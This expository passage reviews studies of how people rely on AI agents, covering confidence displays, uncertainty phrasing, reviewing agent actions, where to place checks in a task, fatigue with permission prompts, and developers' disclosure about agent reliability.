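A study needs to measure both over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs a person accepts) and under-reliance (the share of right outputs they reject), because two people can agree with an agent equally often and differ on both. Suppose an agent is right on 70 of 100 tasks. Someone who accepts 70 outputs at random has an over-reliance of about 0.7 and an under-reliance of about 0.3, while someone who accepts exactly the 70 right outputs has zero for both.

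Some studies penalize misplaced reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants gained a point for relying on a right answer from a system called Marvin and lost one for relying on a wrong answer.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) uses a questionnaire to ask people how much they trust language models for health information and, separately, how confident they are in deciding when to rely on them. Someone could score high on both and still accept most of a model's wrong answers.

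### What people infer from an explanation

Most users never see a confidence score and have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. Its 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from either MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, or a set of trivia questions.

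People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. Confidence scores that researchers computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, respectively. The token probabilities therefore contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

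People's estimates were also worse calibrated than the models' own probabilities, and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, which is probably worse than participants expected. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor ranking as easily.

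Another experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long explanations, 34 for the short ones, and about 9 for the shortest, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Across the three models, the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. An agent that adds three paragraphs about fare rules to its refund message may therefore make the employee more confident that the money arrived without giving any better evidence that it did.

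### When the displayed percentage is wrong

Showing a number helps only if the number is right, because people tend to take it at face value. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence differed between three groups of 42:

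| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from first to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident display led people to take more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Only 11 of the 42 people who saw the overconfident display recognized it as overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 who saw the underconfident one recognized it as underconfident.

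Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. This time they told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, and those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice. But they lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more right advice. On balance, their results didn't improve. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a similar result by He and colleagues, in which an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses reduced reliance overall instead of making it more selective.

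An operator who knows that an agent is right only 70% of the time when it reports 80% confidence should correct the number before showing it to users, for instance with Platt scaling, rather than display 80% with a warning.

### Six ways to report the same refund

The percentage is only one possible format. Here is how an airline could present the refund from the previous section to an employee:

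| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 93% likely to have reached the card |
| Frequency | Of 120 similar refunds, 111 reached the card |
| Phrase | I'm fairly sure the refund has arrived |
| Marked passage | The amount is in plain text, and the card number is highlighted as uncertain |
| Request for confirmation | Send $686 to the card ending in 4410? This can't be undone |
| Report of checks | Checked: amount, booking number. Not checked: bank records |

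Unlike a bare 93%, a frequency shows how much evidence is behind the success rate. It also makes clear that the number describes a group of similar tasks. Confusing wording can spoil this advantage, and a frequency is easier to use when it gives one count out of one total. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested a display for a medical-style classification in which users were shown that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. To work out how far to trust a "benign" verdict, the reader has to ignore the 100 and divide 51 by 72, which gives 71%.

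Marking uncertain passages seems more informative than giving a single score because it shows where the doubt lies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these two displays and a third that scored each reasoning step separately. The analysis covered 192 people with university degrees but no medical job. Each got eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

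| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 55% | 23% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Uncertain words marked | 57% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Marking uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, probably because unmarked text looks approved. The marks were also based on token probabilities, which can be low for an unusual word in a true sentence and high for a familiar word in a false one.

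The scores for each step had a different effect. Participants who saw them clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They apparently relied on the scores instead of checking. That would be reasonable if the scores were good, but Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select them for quality, and models' reports of this kind are often overconfident. The test therefore shows how people respond to the scores models currently produce, and better scores could make any of these formats more useful.

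### Choosing phrases by what readers infer

Phrases that express doubt fit naturally into a conversation, and small differences in their wording can affect how far people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. The first person may have worked better because it makes it clearer that the doubt is about this answer.

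To calibrate a phrase, an operator has to measure what probability readers infer from it by showing it to a sample of users, asking how likely the answer is to be right, and averaging their estimates. The agent should then use the phrase whose average is closest to its own corrected confidence, because that gives readers the best expected Brier score. If readers take "not sure" to mean 0.40, "somewhat sure" 0.60 and "sure" 0.85, the agent should use "not sure" below 0.50, "sure" above 0.725, and "somewhat sure" in between.

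Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on their existing data by keeping only the cases in which the wording expressed a low, medium or high level of confidence that matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can find a better one, such as an airline employee who can call the bank.

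Phrases are too coarse for some decisions. In the example above, an agent with a confidence of 0.98 would say "sure", and readers would take that to mean 0.85. If the airline requires 0.95 before closing a complaint, the employee would check unnecessarily. Adding the phrase "almost certain" would help, provided readers take it to mean about 0.98.

The operator shouldn't let a language model guess how people read a phrase like "very likely", since *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models attach different probabilities to such phrases than people do. Models can still learn to express uncertainty in either words or numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a version trained to give numbers scored 0.78 to 0.81 for faithfulness to the model's actual uncertainty on three sets of factual questions, and one trained to write hedges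 scored 0.76 to 0.78. The paper also suggests matching hedges to how each user reads them, because one person may take "probably" to mean what another means by "almost certainly".

### Reviewing an agent that acts

When an agent has taken thirty actions, the user has to judge those actions as well as its written output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that controls a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log with screenshots.

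In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. Even with all the controls they had, ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended in a wrong result. When one participant ordered a pizza with side dishes, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

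The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes it easy to see that the process looks reasonable.

A new interface built around requirements and assumptions did less well in the third study, again with 12 people. Its users found errors faster than people using the old interface, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Twelve people are too few to settle the size of these effects, but the higher confidence is a warning that a report listing what an agent has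 checked can reassure readers even when one of the checks is wrong.

Users also rely on other shortcuts that can mislead them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

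An agent's report of its checks should let the user verify the important ones, for example by linking "amount matches fare" to the fare rule itself. It should also list choices the agent made for the user. If a passenger asked for a refund "to my card" and has two cards on file, the report should say at the top which card the agent chose. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitoring programs can find such choices in long runs and point to evidence that the user can check.

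### Where a warning belongs in a long task

A warning at the end of a task comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone out, and it wastes time even when users can still undo the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat where to place checks as a problem of minimizing time. When people find a mistake at the end, they search the steps from the beginning, explain what went wrong and wait while the agent redoes everything after the mistake. A check halfway through takes time but limits how much the agent has to redo.

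The main trade-off fits in one line if we ignore search time and repeated errors. Suppose a task has *N* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and redoing a step takes time *t*. A check after step *j* finds an earlier mistake with probability 1 − *p^j*, and then saves the agent from redoing the *N* − *j* steps that follow. If the check takes less time than

$$(1-p^{\,j})(N-j)\,t,$$

it is worth making. Zhou and colleagues' shopping task had eight steps, a success rate of 87.5% per step and a redo time of 20 seconds. A check after the first step would save about 18 seconds on average, one after the fourth 33 seconds, and one after the seventh only 12. With a success rate of 99% per step, a check after the fourth step would save about three seconds, which is less than most people need to read a screen.

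Zhou and colleagues' full method can place several checks and also counts the time needed to find an error. They tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred the intermediate checks. Early errors took 29% less time to deal with, errors in the middle 2% less, and late ones 4.5% more.

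Every task in this comparison contained an error, so the saving would be smaller for an agent that usually succeeds. Checking early still seems sensible, because the first wrong step in Lin and colleagues' household tasks typically came in the first third of the run.

Time is the wrong measure for an irreversible action. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. For a refund, the agent could ask early on whether it has understood the request, and again just before sending the money.

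### How people come to ignore warnings

Each request for confirmation makes the next one less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

A test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic used the results to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts by default, so independent tests would be valuable.

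Asking users for approval less often would not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. A more useful prompt would state the effect, such as "Delete 214 files with no backup?"

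Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and infers that people read plans more carefully. Plans may also need changing more often, since reading one can show users that they forgot to mention something. Either way, it is better to catch a misunderstanding in the plan than many commands later, though a plan can't reveal mistakes that the agent makes afterwards.

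What users have experienced or read can make them more or less attentive to an agent's permission requests, regardless of how risky the current request is. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner paid less attention to the requests as they became familiar, while another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

An agent can use a calibrated reliability score to decide which requests to show the user. Under the cost threshold from the previous section, it can take low-risk actions without asking and log them for the operator to audit, since users can't object to actions they never see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the alternative to constant prompts is often automatic review by a language model, over which users may have little or no control.

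### What developers tell users about reliability

Users can judge a score better if they know how the agent did in tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers read public documents and asked the companies for corrections but didn't test the agents.

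| What the Index looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Report results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Disclose no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Have no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Show a detailed record of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Document a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying language model. This matters because tools, memory and permissions can change how a model behaves. Other developers may have run such tests, but users can't take unpublished results into account. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments.

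Disclosure was weakest for agents that businesses build on a platform, where 66% of the safety-related entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform's developer can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the underlying model. If an airline built its refund agent this way, the developer couldn't tell passengers how often the airline's refunds arrive, even if it published every test result. The airline could work that out from its bank records and show the figure next to the agent's message.
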